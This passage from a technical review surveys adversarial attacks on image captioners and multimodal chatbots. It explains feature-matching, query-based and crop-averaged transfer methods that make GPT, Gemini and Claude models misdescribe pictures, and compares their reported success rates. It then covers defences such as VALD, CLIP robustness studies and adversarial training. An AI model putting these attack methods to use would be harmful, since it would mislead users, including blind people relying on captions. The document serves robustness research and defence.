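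An attacker with full access to the captioner can also make it output sentences that describe no picture, whereas matching the features of a target photograph only produces the caption that photograph would have received.

### Attacking a captioner without its weights

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Zhao, Pang and colleagues tested a feature-matching attack, known as AttackVLM, on models whose weights they treated as secret. For each ImageNet photograph, they picked a random COCO caption as the target and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to illustrate it. They then altered the photograph over 100 rounds, within a budget of 8/255, to move its features towards those of the generated picture. They computed these features with public encoders such as CLIP, which served as surrogates, or stand-ins, for the secret models. On one CLIP encoder,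 each picture took about 0.6 seconds.

Matching the photograph's features directly to the target sentence, instead of to the generated picture, transferred worse to all six captioners, although it scored far better on the surrogate. With one CLIP encoder, the altered photograph's similarity to the sentence reached 0.570, against 0.302 when its features were matched to the picture. The direct attack apparently exploited peculiarities of the surrogate's link between images and text that other models did not share.

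If the attacker can also send pictures to the captioner and read its replies, the replies can guide the search. Let $F(x)$ be the similarity between the reply to picture $x$ and the target sentence, as a public text encoder measures it. The attacker tries $N$ random variations $\delta_n$ of size σ and estimates the gradient from how much each one helps:

$$\nabla F(x)\approx\frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[F(x+\sigma\delta_n)-F(x)\big]\,\delta_n.$$

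Zhao and colleagues used eight steps with 100 variations each, or roughly 800 replies per picture. The table gives the average similarity between the model's reply and the target sentence, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Parameters | Unaltered picture | Transfer alone | Transfer, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 224 million | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
| UniDiffuser | 1.4 billion | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
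| Img2Prompt | 1.7 billion | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 3.7 billion | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 13.3 billion | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 14.1 billion | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Unrelated sentences score around 0.4 on this scale, so transfer alone had almost no effect on LLaVA or Img2Prompt and a modest one on BLIP-2. BLIP was both a surrogate and a victim, which may explain its high score. These scores are average similarities and don't measure how many pictures produced a false caption, so they don't establish the high success rate claimed in the abstract.

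Successful attacks reproduce the target's meaning more than its words. In one example, the target for a picture of an armchair shaped like an avocado was "a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911", and BLIP-2 produced the caption "a pencil drawing of sports car is shown".

### What makes a perturbation transfer

An image that fools one encoder could also fool a captioner for any of three reasons. The captioner may use the same encoder weights, its encoder may have been trained on similar data with a similar loss, or nearly all image encoders may rely on the same fragile features, as the work on classifiers suggested.

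The attack works better when the attacker has the captioner's exact encoder weights. AttackVLM hardly affected LLaVA by transfer, but in *VALD*, Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026) ran the same image-matching attack on LLaVA-1.5 with access to the encoder's weights, and the similarity between its captions and the true ones dropped from 0.722 to 0.268. The contrast is large, but this is not a controlled comparison because the two studies used different versions of LLaVA and different measures.

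Transfer does not require shared weights, though. Before language models became common decoders, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning*, trained a network to produce perturbations in a single pass. Earlier attacks needed around 1,000 rounds per picture. The training used three losses, which moved the altered picture's features away from the original's, moved the picture away from its true caption in a space shared by images and text, and made the new caption as different as possible. Wu and colleagues report that the altered pictures misled captioners with other designs or other training data, and even a commercial captioning service. Their attack was untargeted, which is easier than a targeted one.

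Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, provided the most systematic evidence on transfer. They computed one universal perturbation, limited to 12/255, and added it to every picture. They used a pool of up to 64 surrogate CLIP encoders, none of which were used in the models they attacked. To save computation, they used only a few encoders in each round, chosen mainly because the current perturbation fooled them least. With a pool of 16, using one encoder per round worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days of GPU time instead of 8.

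The table gives the percentage by which the perturbation lowered each model's CIDEr score on COCO. The first column of results is for Meta-UAP, an older attack designed for image classifiers.

| Captioner | Meta-UAP | 1 CLIP encoder | 16 encoders | 32 encoders | 64 encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 19.2 | 34.1 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 53.3 |
| LLaVA-7B | 11.1 | 9.4 | 21.0 | 24.2 | 29.6 |
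| MiniGPT-4 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 23.2 | 24.6 | 28.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 10.3 | 18.9 | 44.8 | 52.9 | 64.1 |

Huang and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but 53.3% means that the score fell by about half, not that half of the captions became false. Schlarmann and Hein's attack at 1/255 lowered a larger OpenFlamingo model's score by 89%. That attack had full access to the model and used a separate perturbation for each picture.

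The number of surrogates has a clear effect. In separate tests, Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on ResNet encoders worked poorly on transformer encoders, but those computed on transformers also worked on convolutional networks. The choice of photographs used to compute the perturbation made no real difference.

The photographs in that last test are not the data that trained the encoders, and the evidence about the encoders' own training data is weaker. Perturbations made with CLIP models trained on satellite and aerial images looked like such images, so the training data does affect the fragile features. But neither Huang and colleagues nor the other studies of transfer to captioners described here trained the same design on different datasets and measured how well attacks transferred between the resulting models. Evidence about the training loss is similarly limited,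 because nearly all the surrogates and victims were trained contrastively.

The Meta-UAP column provides weak evidence about both. Meta-UAP, a perturbation designed for classifiers, harmed LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 about as much as one computed on a single CLIP encoder. Across eight sets of images, it also lowered the accuracy of CLIP encoders by 50.8%, compared with 48.4% for the single CLIP surrogate. The comparison is rough because Meta-UAP used several classifiers and a different method. Still, if training on web text were the main source of the shared weakness, a perturbation designed for classifiers should have been noticeably less effective against CLIP.

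### GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude

None of these attacks established how easily an outsider could choose what a leading commercial model reports. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-ran AttackVLM on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, allowing each colour value to change by at most 16/255 of its range, and it succeeded in 0–2% of cases. Their own method, M-Attack, differs mainly in that every round takes a random crop covering between half and all of the altered picture, enlarges it to full size, and moves the crop's features towards the target's. It averages the result over three CLIP encoders.

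Cropping probably helps because the perturbation has to resemble the target wherever the crop falls, so it can't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. Without cropping, the altered pictures matched the target most closely on the surrogates but transferred worst, as Zhao and colleagues had also found when matching text. The failed perturbations were spread almost evenly over the picture, like noise, while M-Attack concentrated recognisable details near the centre. Using one encoder instead of three reduced success by about 40%.

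Li and colleagues tested the attacks by having the commercial model describe the pictures. A language model then rated how similar each description was to that of the target picture on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.3 counted as successes. As a separate check, the researchers labelled each target picture with several keywords by hand, used GPT-4o to look for them in the descriptions, and reviewed 20% of its decisions themselves. The researchers therefore designed the test of their own attack and did some of the grading, while GPT-4o both graded descriptions and was one of the models attacked. The main results come from 100 pictures.

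| Budget and criterion | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255, similarity above 0.3 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255, similarity above 0.3 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255, similarity above 0.3 | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| 16/255, at least one keyword | 82% | 75% | 31% |
| 16/255, over half the keywords | 54% | 53% | 18% |
| 16/255, every keyword | 13% | 11% | 3% |

For GPT-4o, the 0.3 threshold was easier to meet than a match on a single keyword. Failed attacks such as AttackVLM hardly ever passed it, so passing still means something, but a description that passes may get only the main object right. If the target shows a child eating cake, mentioning a child could be enough.

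Models that reason at length before answering were no safer. M-Attack succeeded on OpenAI's o1 in 94% of cases. On Claude 3.7, it succeeded in 35% of cases with extended reasoning and 37% without. Li and colleagues suggest that these models reason only about text, after the same kind of visual component has processed the picture.

### Comparing the rates from 2026

Before setting one study's rates beside another's, it helps to compare what each allowed the attacker and what it counted.

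| Study | What the attacker has | Budget | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and Hein | The whole model | 1/255 and 4/255 | The output contains the exact sentence |
| Zini and colleagues | The encoder | About 13/255 to 51/255 | A language model accepts the meaning |
| Zhao and colleagues | Other encoders, sometimes also replies | 8/255 | Average similarity to the target |
| Huang and colleagues | Other encoders | 12/255 | Loss of CIDEr |
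| Li and colleagues (M-Attack) | Other encoders | 16/255 | Similarity above 0.3 |

M-Attack reached its 95% success rate on GPT-4o with changes of up to 16 grey levels, 16 times the smaller limit used on OpenFlamingo, and with a much looser standard for success. Success rates are therefore most informative when compared with others from the same study. Changes of 16 grey levels can also be visible in smooth areas such as sky.

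*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) offers such a comparison on newer models. It applies M-Attack and a newer method, FRA-Attack, to 1,000 image pairs and includes results at a similarity threshold of 0.9.

| Model | M-Attack, above 0.9 | FRA-Attack, above 0.9 | FRA-Attack, average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 0.427 |
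| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 3.8% | 0.411 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0% | 12.1% | 0.613 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.1% | 12.1% | 0.595 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0.456 |

GPT-5.4's average similarity of 0.411 would pass M-Attack's original threshold, yet under 4% of its descriptions closely matched the target's full description. The order of the companies also reversed, with Claude 3.5 the hardest of the three to mislead in 2025 and the Claude models the easiest here under both attacks. A company's good result in one year therefore doesn't reliably predict how its next model will perform.

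*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. The large gap between these rates and 12.1% means little unless both studies used the same threshold. The increase from 4.6 to 4.7 is more useful, and suggests that a newer version is not necessarily harder to fool.

Two papers from 2026 describe methods that could make the attack more practical. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) presents a single perturbation that steers any picture towards a chosen target. On pictures not used to compute the perturbation, the method beat the best earlier one by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial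 Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) address the loss of detail when a single vector represents the whole picture. Their method sorts the patch vectors of both pictures into groups, pairs the groups to minimise the total mismatch, and loosens the pairing where a group has no good counterpart. It also varies brightness and colour balance during the search, so that the perturbation depends less on how one encoder processes a picture. They report that it outperforms earlier attacks on commercial models.

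The attacks also work on commercial chatbots. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples from the browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described an altered image of a panda as a dog, and an altered image of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. Because these examples were selected, they show that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds.

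### Where transfer breaks down

Attacks transfer least reliably when the attacker's encoders differ from the victim's. AttackVLM had little effect on LLaVA, attacks built on convolutional surrogates transferred poorly to transformers, and M-Attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255 succeeded on Claude 3.5 one time in twenty. Improvements over the last two years came largely from better search methods and more surrogates, so these failures may reflect the attack used more than the model's robustness.

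Attackers have much less control over a caption's wording than over its subject. Schlarmann and Hein could make OpenFlamingo produce a chosen sentence because they had access to its gradients. M-Attack's highest rate of conveying every keyword to a commercial model was 20%, on o1, and a few keywords are far less than a full sentence. An attacker without access to a commercial captioner's weights could plausibly make it report the wrong animal, but the fake password request is still a threat mainly to models with public weights.

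Many perturbations are also fragile. In *Light as Deception*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that denoising can often undo attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. Blurring can also help. M-Attack cut the similarity between LLaVA's captions and the true ones from 0.722 to 0.360, but a defence by Kadvil and colleagues that combined captions of slightly blurred copies brought it back to 0.707. The resizing and compression that websites apply also remove fine detail, so they may weaken attacks in practice. But an attacker who expects a particular treatment can prepare for it. M-Attack already optimises over crops, and combining captions of cropped copies left the score at 0.359, no better than with no defence.

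### Detecting an altered picture

This fragility gives defenders a way to notice an attack. Cropping or blurring a normal photograph slightly should leave its features almost unchanged, whereas a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values may lose its effect. VALD makes $K=10$ copies $T_k(x)$ of each picture by cropping, masking some pixels, blurring and JPEG compression. It treats the picture as clean if

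$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{sim}\big(z(x),\,z(T_k(x))\big)\ge\tau,$$

where $z$ gives the encoder's features, $\operatorname{sim}$ measures their similarity, and τ is a threshold that about 95% of clean pictures pass. Setting it requires no examples of attacks.

If a picture fails this check, the captioner describes the original and all ten copies, and VALD measures how much the captions differ. When they differ strongly, Gemma 3, a larger language model with 27 billion parameters, receives the eleven captions but not the picture and writes a new caption from the details they share. In one example, most captions mentioned a stop sign but only one mentioned parked cars, so the final caption kept the sign and left out the cars.

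Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD against three attacks on LLaVA, MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen3-VL. VALD detected between 91.2% and 99.9% of altered pictures and passed 93–96% of clean ones. The table gives the similarity between LLaVA's captions and the human ones.

| Pictures | No defence | SmoothVLM | VALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.722 | 0.713 | 0.723 |
| AttackVLM's image matching | 0.268 | 0.679 | 0.716 |
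| MixAttack | 0.440 | 0.653 | 0.701 |
| M-Attack | 0.360 | 0.667 | 0.673 |

SmoothVLM, an earlier defence, also captions several masked copies of a picture but then picks one of the captions. A LLaVA model with an encoder retrained to resist attacks also did worse than VALD, scoring 0.517–0.586 on the altered pictures.

Kadvil and colleagues report a precision of 100%, but their attack tests contained only altered pictures, so every picture the detector flagged was bound to be altered. Suppose that 100 pictures out of 100,000 are altered and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It would flag about 5,000 clean pictures and at most 100 altered ones, so roughly 98% of its alarms would be false. A system that rejected every flagged picture would be almost unusable for a blind person browsing the web. False alarms do less harm in VALD because it still captions the pictures it flags,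 and its score on unaltered pictures did not fall.

The false alarms mainly slow captioning down. Captioning with VALD takes 1.9 seconds for a picture that passes the first check, compared with 1.8 seconds without a defence, and 22.9 seconds for one that goes through every stage. If 5% of pictures go through every stage, the average is about 3 seconds.

Keeping the details that most captions share fails when most of them contain the same mistake. Kadvil and colleagues describe a heavily altered photograph of two motorcycles. The captioner reported a third motorcycle in most of the copies, and the final caption included it too. An attacker who knows about VALD could aim for this result by optimising a perturbation over crops, blurs, masks and compression together. This would be harder and might need a larger perturbation, but M-Attack's success against cropping suggests it is feasible.

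Attackers can also mislead captioners without fine pixel noise. Yang and colleagues changed the lighting of a photograph to mislead CLIPCap, BLIP and BLIP-2. ChatGPT suggested plausible colours and a direction for the light, a relighting model applied them, and the attack then adjusted the light to make the picture's features fit its true caption less well. A perturbation budget does not limit such a change, since whole areas of the picture may become much brighter or darker. Blurred and compressed copies would keep the altered lighting, so a detector that looks for disagreement between copies might find very little.

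## Whether more web data makes models harder to fool, measured 2021–2025

Odd lighting, a sketch, or a chair photographed from underneath can mislead a captioner even when nobody intends it to. Distributional robustness is the ability to stay accurate on such images. It differs from resistance to perturbations that an attacker computes, although papers often call both "robustness". Models trained on web image-text pairs handle unusual images well, but this does not show that they are also harder to attack.

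For a classifier $f$, ordinary pictures $D$ and unusual pictures $D'$, the two error rates are

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D'}\big[f(x)\neq y\big]\quad\text{and}\quad\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{for some}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\big].$$

The rate on the left counts mistakes on pictures collected without trying to fool the model being tested. The rate on the right counts a picture as a mistake if any allowed change to it fools the model, and the attacker searches for one. The two rates can differ widely. CLIP, for example, is unusually good with sketches and paintings, yet a white-box attack can reduce its accuracy to zero.

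### CLIP on unusual images

ImageNetV2 is a second set of test photographs, collected by closely following the original ImageNet procedure. People do equally well on both sets, but most classifiers trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the newer one. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports a loss of only 6 points for OpenAI's 2021 CLIP models. CLIP also lost less accuracy on sketches, on paintings and sculptures (ImageNet-R), and on objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints (ObjectNet).

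A model that is better on ordinary photographs is usually better on unusual ones too, so researchers compare it with what its ordinary accuracy would predict. They fit a curve β to many ImageNet classifiers and define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{D'}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{D}(f)\big).$$

If classifiers with 70% accuracy on ordinary photographs typically score 40% on sketches, a model that scores 70% on the photographs and 52% on the sketches has an effective robustness of 12 points. Earlier experiments cited by Fang and colleagues found that training on a random subset of a dataset changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. The size of CLIP's dataset, 400 million pairs, could therefore explain why CLIP is accurate, but not why its accuracy drops so little on unusual images.

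To find out whether captions made CLIP robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs and this text, using CLIP's contrastive loss, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both models had roughly the same effective robustness as other ImageNet classifiers. The researchers also trained an encoder on 15 million YFCC images without text, then fine-tuned it, using captions only to look up class names. This method used no language model and matched the accuracy of CLIP training. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes from the diversity of its images, and that text helps indirectly, because nobody has to label the images by hand.

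The captions were cleaner than most alt-text, though. The correct class name appeared in the text for 94% of the photographs, so the experiment provides little evidence about captions that don't match their images. The models were also weak, with at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. Keeping only English text made the captions cleaner but removed a fifth of the pairs, and accuracy fell to 26.5%. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

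If the images matter most, the choice of web source should affect robustness. In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues trained CLIP models with the same encoder design on 5 to 15 million image-text pairs from each of six sources: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual 12M, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo company Shutterstock. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. No source was best on every test, and the more carefully curated Wikipedia data did not reliably beat data with minimal filtering.

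A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had an effective robustness between those of models trained on either source alone. Doubling the mixture to 30 million pairs did not change this. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the proportions of the two sources, effective robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Adding data from a weaker source can therefore make a model less robust at a given accuracy, even though the dataset is larger.

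Nguyen and colleagues also note that filtering web data with CLIP, as LAION did, produces new CLIP models that cope better with some unusual images, such as sketches or objects seen from unfamiliar viewpoints. But in the sticky-note tests of typographic attacks, the same kind of filtering made models easier to mislead with a written word.

### Thirty-six models and six kinds of alteration

Unlike these two teams, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested altered pictures in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They compared 36 image models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Some had learned from class labels, some from image-text pairs, and others from images alone. Each model had to name the object in ImageNet pictures that had been altered in one of six ways.

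| Alteration | What the model saw |
|---|---|
| Random colour changes | A photograph with its hue, saturation, contrast or brightness shifted by a random amount |
| Circular masks | A photograph under a semi-transparent pattern of circles, at four opacities |
| Polygon masks | A photograph under a coloured grid of polygons, in seven versions |
| New backgrounds | An object cut out and placed on black or on a noise pattern |
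| ImageNet-C | A photograph with one of 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather or digital damage, at five severities |
| ImageNet-R | A painting, sketch, piece of embroidery or other rendition of the object |

The attack success rate is the share of pictures that a model gets right before the alteration and wrong after it. ImageNet-R has no unaltered originals, so Zimmerli and colleagues estimated its rate from the drop in accuracy compared with ordinary photographs of the same classes. On alterations where they could calculate both the actual rate and the estimate, the estimate was about 3 points too low on average. Their overall score is the average of the six categories.

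Zimmerli and colleagues test every model with the same masks and the same kinds of damage, which they describe as black-box attacks. They do not search for changes that fool a particular model, so the study is a demanding test of distributional robustness more than of resistance to computed perturbations. The term "adversarial robustness" in the title is therefore generous.

### What a thousand times more images buys

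Considering the amount of training data alone, Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the success rate, in percent, as

$$55.53-3.16\log_{10}(\text{images}).$$

Each tenfold increase in data lowers the rate by 3.16 points. Going from 3 million images, about the size of Conceptual Captions, to 3 billion is three tenfold increases, so the formula predicts a fall of 9.5 points, from about 35% to 26%.

Researchers usually give bigger models more data, however. In this collection the correlation between data size and model size is 0.59, so the formula credits the data with some of what the larger models achieved. With both included, the fit becomes

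$$137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{images})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

The same increase from 3 million to 3 billion images now lowers the rate by only 1.4 points. Giving the model 29% more parameters would lower it by the same amount with no extra images.

The DINOv2 models support the estimate for model size, because all four were trained on the same 142 million images. The average attack success rate falls from 32.6% against the smallest model to 10.3% against the largest, which has 50 times as many parameters. That is a drop of about 13 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters, close to the 12.5 in the formula.

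The tiny figure for data is less convincing. The models with the least data were trained on ImageNet and its labels, which gives them an advantage on tests made from ImageNet pictures and may hide part of the benefit of web data. Comparisons between similar models suggest a larger effect. MetaCLIP, which selects web image-text pairs by their metadata, produced two large CLIP models of the same size. The one trained on 400 million pairs had a rate of 27.1% and the one trained on 2.5 billion had 24.3%, a drop of 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data. The same calculation gives a drop of 2.5 points for two smaller CLIP models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B.

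These are only two pairs, and Zimmerli and colleagues report no margins of error for their formulas. Still, every estimate suggests that training on more web data makes a model slightly harder to fool with such alterations. Schmidt and colleagues also predicted that more examples would help, but their theory concerned the worst change an attacker could find, which this study did not look for.

Much of the benefit seems to come from training on similar pictures. With more data, the success rate fell most steeply on ImageNet-R, and Zimmerli and colleagues suggest this is because huge web datasets already include many paintings and drawings. These datasets contain few photographs with artificial noise, and the success rate on ImageNet-C fell less steeply. Perturbations computed for a particular model would be even rarer in web data.

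### Curation against volume

Zimmerli and colleagues report that most CLIP models did worse than predicted from the amount of data they were trained on, whereas DINOv2, trained on a far smaller curated collection, did better. The table compares several models' actual rates with the rates predicted by both formulas, rounded to whole percentages. The actual rates are averages across all six categories, although a summary table in the paper's appendix leaves out ImageNet-R.

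| Model | Training images | Parameters | Actual rate | Predicted from data | Predicted from data and model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B-32, LAION-2B | 2 billion | 151 million | 40% | 26% | 31% |
| CLIP ViT-L-14, MetaCLIP | 400 million | 428 million | 27% | 28% | 26% |
| CLIP ViT-L-14, MetaCLIP | 2.5 billion | 428 million | 24% | 26% | 25% |
| SigLIP2-SO400 | 22 billion | 1.14 billion | 16% | 23% | 19% |
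| PaliGemma | 22 billion | 2.92 billion | 32% | 23% | 14% |
| Swinv2-L | 14 million | 198 million | 17% | 33% | 30% |
| DINOv2-S | 142 million | 23 million | 33% | 30% | 42% |
| DINOv2-G | 142 million | 1.14 billion | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Swinv2-L, a classifier trained on labelled ImageNet pictures, nearly equalled SigLIP2 with less than a thousandth of the data. PaliGemma, a vision-language model that can write captions, was the largest model in the study but failed more than twice as often as the joint formula predicts. Zimmerli and colleagues froze its image features and trained a simple classifier on them for one pass through the data, which may have put it at a disadvantage. They did not test the captions it writes.

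Zimmerli and colleagues explain CLIP's results by assuming that web-collected pairs are low quality. They did not test this by training a model on better text, and their own figures support it only weakly. When the formula accounts for model size, its predictions are within about two points of the results for all five standard ViT-L-14 models. The CLIP models with the worst results are small and use 32-pixel patches, so their design may be as much to blame as their data. This check is partly circular, though, because Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the formula to these models, among others.

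Better selection also produced mixed results. A trained network selected the higher-quality pairs that make up DFN-2B. A ViT-L-14 model trained on them had an average rate of 24.0%, almost the same as the MetaCLIP model with 2.5 billion pairs. It was better than the smaller MetaCLIP model at ignoring colour changes and faint circles, but worse under the most opaque circles, where it failed on 87.7% of pictures against 83.0%. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter removed photographs of partly hidden objects, so the model never learned to recognise them.

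The best of the large CLIP models, EVA02-L-14, had an average rate of 18.5%. It was trained on a mixture of LAION-2B and COYO-700M, and Zimmerli and colleagues attribute its result to combining the two sources. That conflicts with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that mixing sources dilutes the best one. Zimmerli and colleagues describe the designs in this comparison as identical, but they list EVA02 as a different model from the standard ViT-L-14, so its advantage may come from the encoder rather than the data.

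DINOv2's success suggests that a model can do well without billions of images. It is weaker evidence that careful curation was the reason, because DINOv2 differs from CLIP in its training loss and lack of captions as well as its images. CLIP also had to pick class names by comparing text and image vectors, whereas DINOv2 has no text encoder and needs a classifier trained on labelled pictures, presumably from ImageNet. DINOv2 did not do best on every test. Its largest model failed on 17.9% of the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, while SigLIP2-SO400 failed on 4.0%.

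Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted separate lines to models trained on web-crawled data and to the other models. At any given data size, the success rate is about 6.6 points higher for the web-crawled group. The other group presumably consists largely of models trained on ImageNet, so the gap may reflect familiarity with the test more than the quality of web data. The lines reach a success rate of zero at 263 trillion images without web crawling and 7.65 quadrillion with it. Extrapolating that far beyond 22 billion images is unreliable, but it illustrates how slowly more data alone would help.

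Changing the training had a much larger effect on accuracy under the masks. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 for three passes through ImageNet with a faint polygon mask over half the pictures, then tested it on ten easily distinguished classes under a different, much stronger mask. Its accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 26.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 93.3% for six human volunteers. Both models had the same architecture and learned from the same underlying photographs, so the improvement came from training on masked pictures. It carried over to new shapes but much less well to new colours, which suggests that a model has to train on something close to the alteration it will face.

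### Captions of pictures with altered frequencies

A captioner might respond differently from a classifier, since it can get the main object right and still describe the scene wrongly. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, attacked the captions of five models with faint changes to a picture's spatial frequencies. A Fourier transform $\mathcal F$ represents a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading at low frequencies to fine texture at high ones. The attack adds noise $\Delta$ to a narrow band in the middle and converts the result back into a picture:

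$$\tilde I=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(\mathcal F(I)+\Delta\big).$$

The search tries ten versions of the noise at a time, has the model caption each picture, and keeps the version whose caption differs most from the original caption. It repeats this for up to five rounds. Unlike the fixed alterations in Zimmerli and colleagues' study, the noise is chosen for a particular model, using only its captions and no gradients.

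Vice and colleagues measured the change as drift, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the original and new captions. The table shows their average results for all ten image collections and for the four that contain full-size photographs (Conceptual Captions, COCO, Flickr30k and ImageNet).

| Captioner | Parameters | Drift, all ten collections | Drift, full-size photographs |
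|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 2 billion | 0.173 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | 0.157 | 0.122 |
| Qwen2-VL | 7 billion | 0.175 | 0.141 |
| BLIP-2 | 2.7 billion | 0.119 | 0.167 |
| BLIP-2 | 6.7 billion | 0.102 | 0.171 |

Vice and colleagues conclude that architecture affects captions more than size does, because the Qwen models drifted further than BLIP-2 regardless of their number of parameters. The averages over all ten collections support this, but the Qwen models' higher averages come from computer-generated pictures and from CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. On full-size photographs, BLIP-2 drifted slightly further. Size has little effect in either column, but which architecture is more vulnerable depends on the pictures.

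Caption length also complicates the comparison. BLIP-2's captions averaged between 3 and 9 tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the collection, while Qwen's averaged between 9 and 35. Vice and colleagues point out that a longer caption has more that can change. Drift can also rise when a model merely rewords an accurate caption, so it doesn't measure how often captions are false. High-frequency noise that they had optimised to make a model misjudge whether a photograph was real still produced a drift of 0.133 on real photographs, compared with 0.168 for noise aimed at the captions. Much of the drift may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to small changes to the image.

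"Size" in this study means the number of parameters, not the amount of training data. Qwen and BLIP-2 differ in their data, encoders and language models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one of these. To isolate the effect of data volume, researchers would have to train one captioner design on different amounts of web data and attack each version using its own gradients. Zimmerli and colleagues did not use captions or gradients, and Vice and colleagues could not vary the training data.

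## Adversarial training on small and on web-scale data, 2022–2026

Adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed pictures, tests more directly whether web data leaves models vulnerable to computed perturbations. If web image-text pairs made this weakness unavoidable, a model trained on them should stay weak even with adversarial training. Researchers first tried the method on an already trained CLIP model, using about a million labelled photographs. In 2025, a team used it to train a CLIP-type model on web pairs from the start.

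Ordinary CLIP has almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked the CLIP encoder that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo share. They tested it on zero-shot classification, in which CLIP labels images by comparing image and text vectors, without further training. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 74.9% for unaltered photographs and 0.0% at attack budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Accuracy on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R also fell, from 87.9% to zero, so CLIP's skill with unusual images gave no protection.

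### One training step

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label or text, and the average runs over the training data. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so each training step approximates it with a short attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeats the fast gradient sign method with a small step α and trims any change that exceeds the budget:

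$$x^{t+1}=\operatorname{Proj}_\varepsilon\big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big).$$

Schlarmann and colleagues used ten rounds with α = 1/255, and in one version ε = 4/255. A red value of 120 can then reach 124 in four rounds. It stays there for the other six unless its gradient changes sign, in which case it moves back. After the tenth round, training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the altered picture, still with the correct label. The next batch needs fresh perturbations because the old ones exploited weights that have since changed.

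Each round of the attack takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so ten rounds and one weight update take roughly eleven times as much. Attacks with fewer rounds take less. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) put the usual extra computation at 5 to 10 times that of ordinary training. This would be a large addition to CLIP's original training, which went through 400 million image-text pairs 32 times, or 12.8 billion images in total. Schlarmann and colleagues instead fine-tuned the finished encoder with two passes through ImageNet's 1.2 million images. Even at eleven times the normal computation per image, this equals ordinary training on about 26 million images, or 0.2% of CLIP's original computation.

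### Class texts or original features

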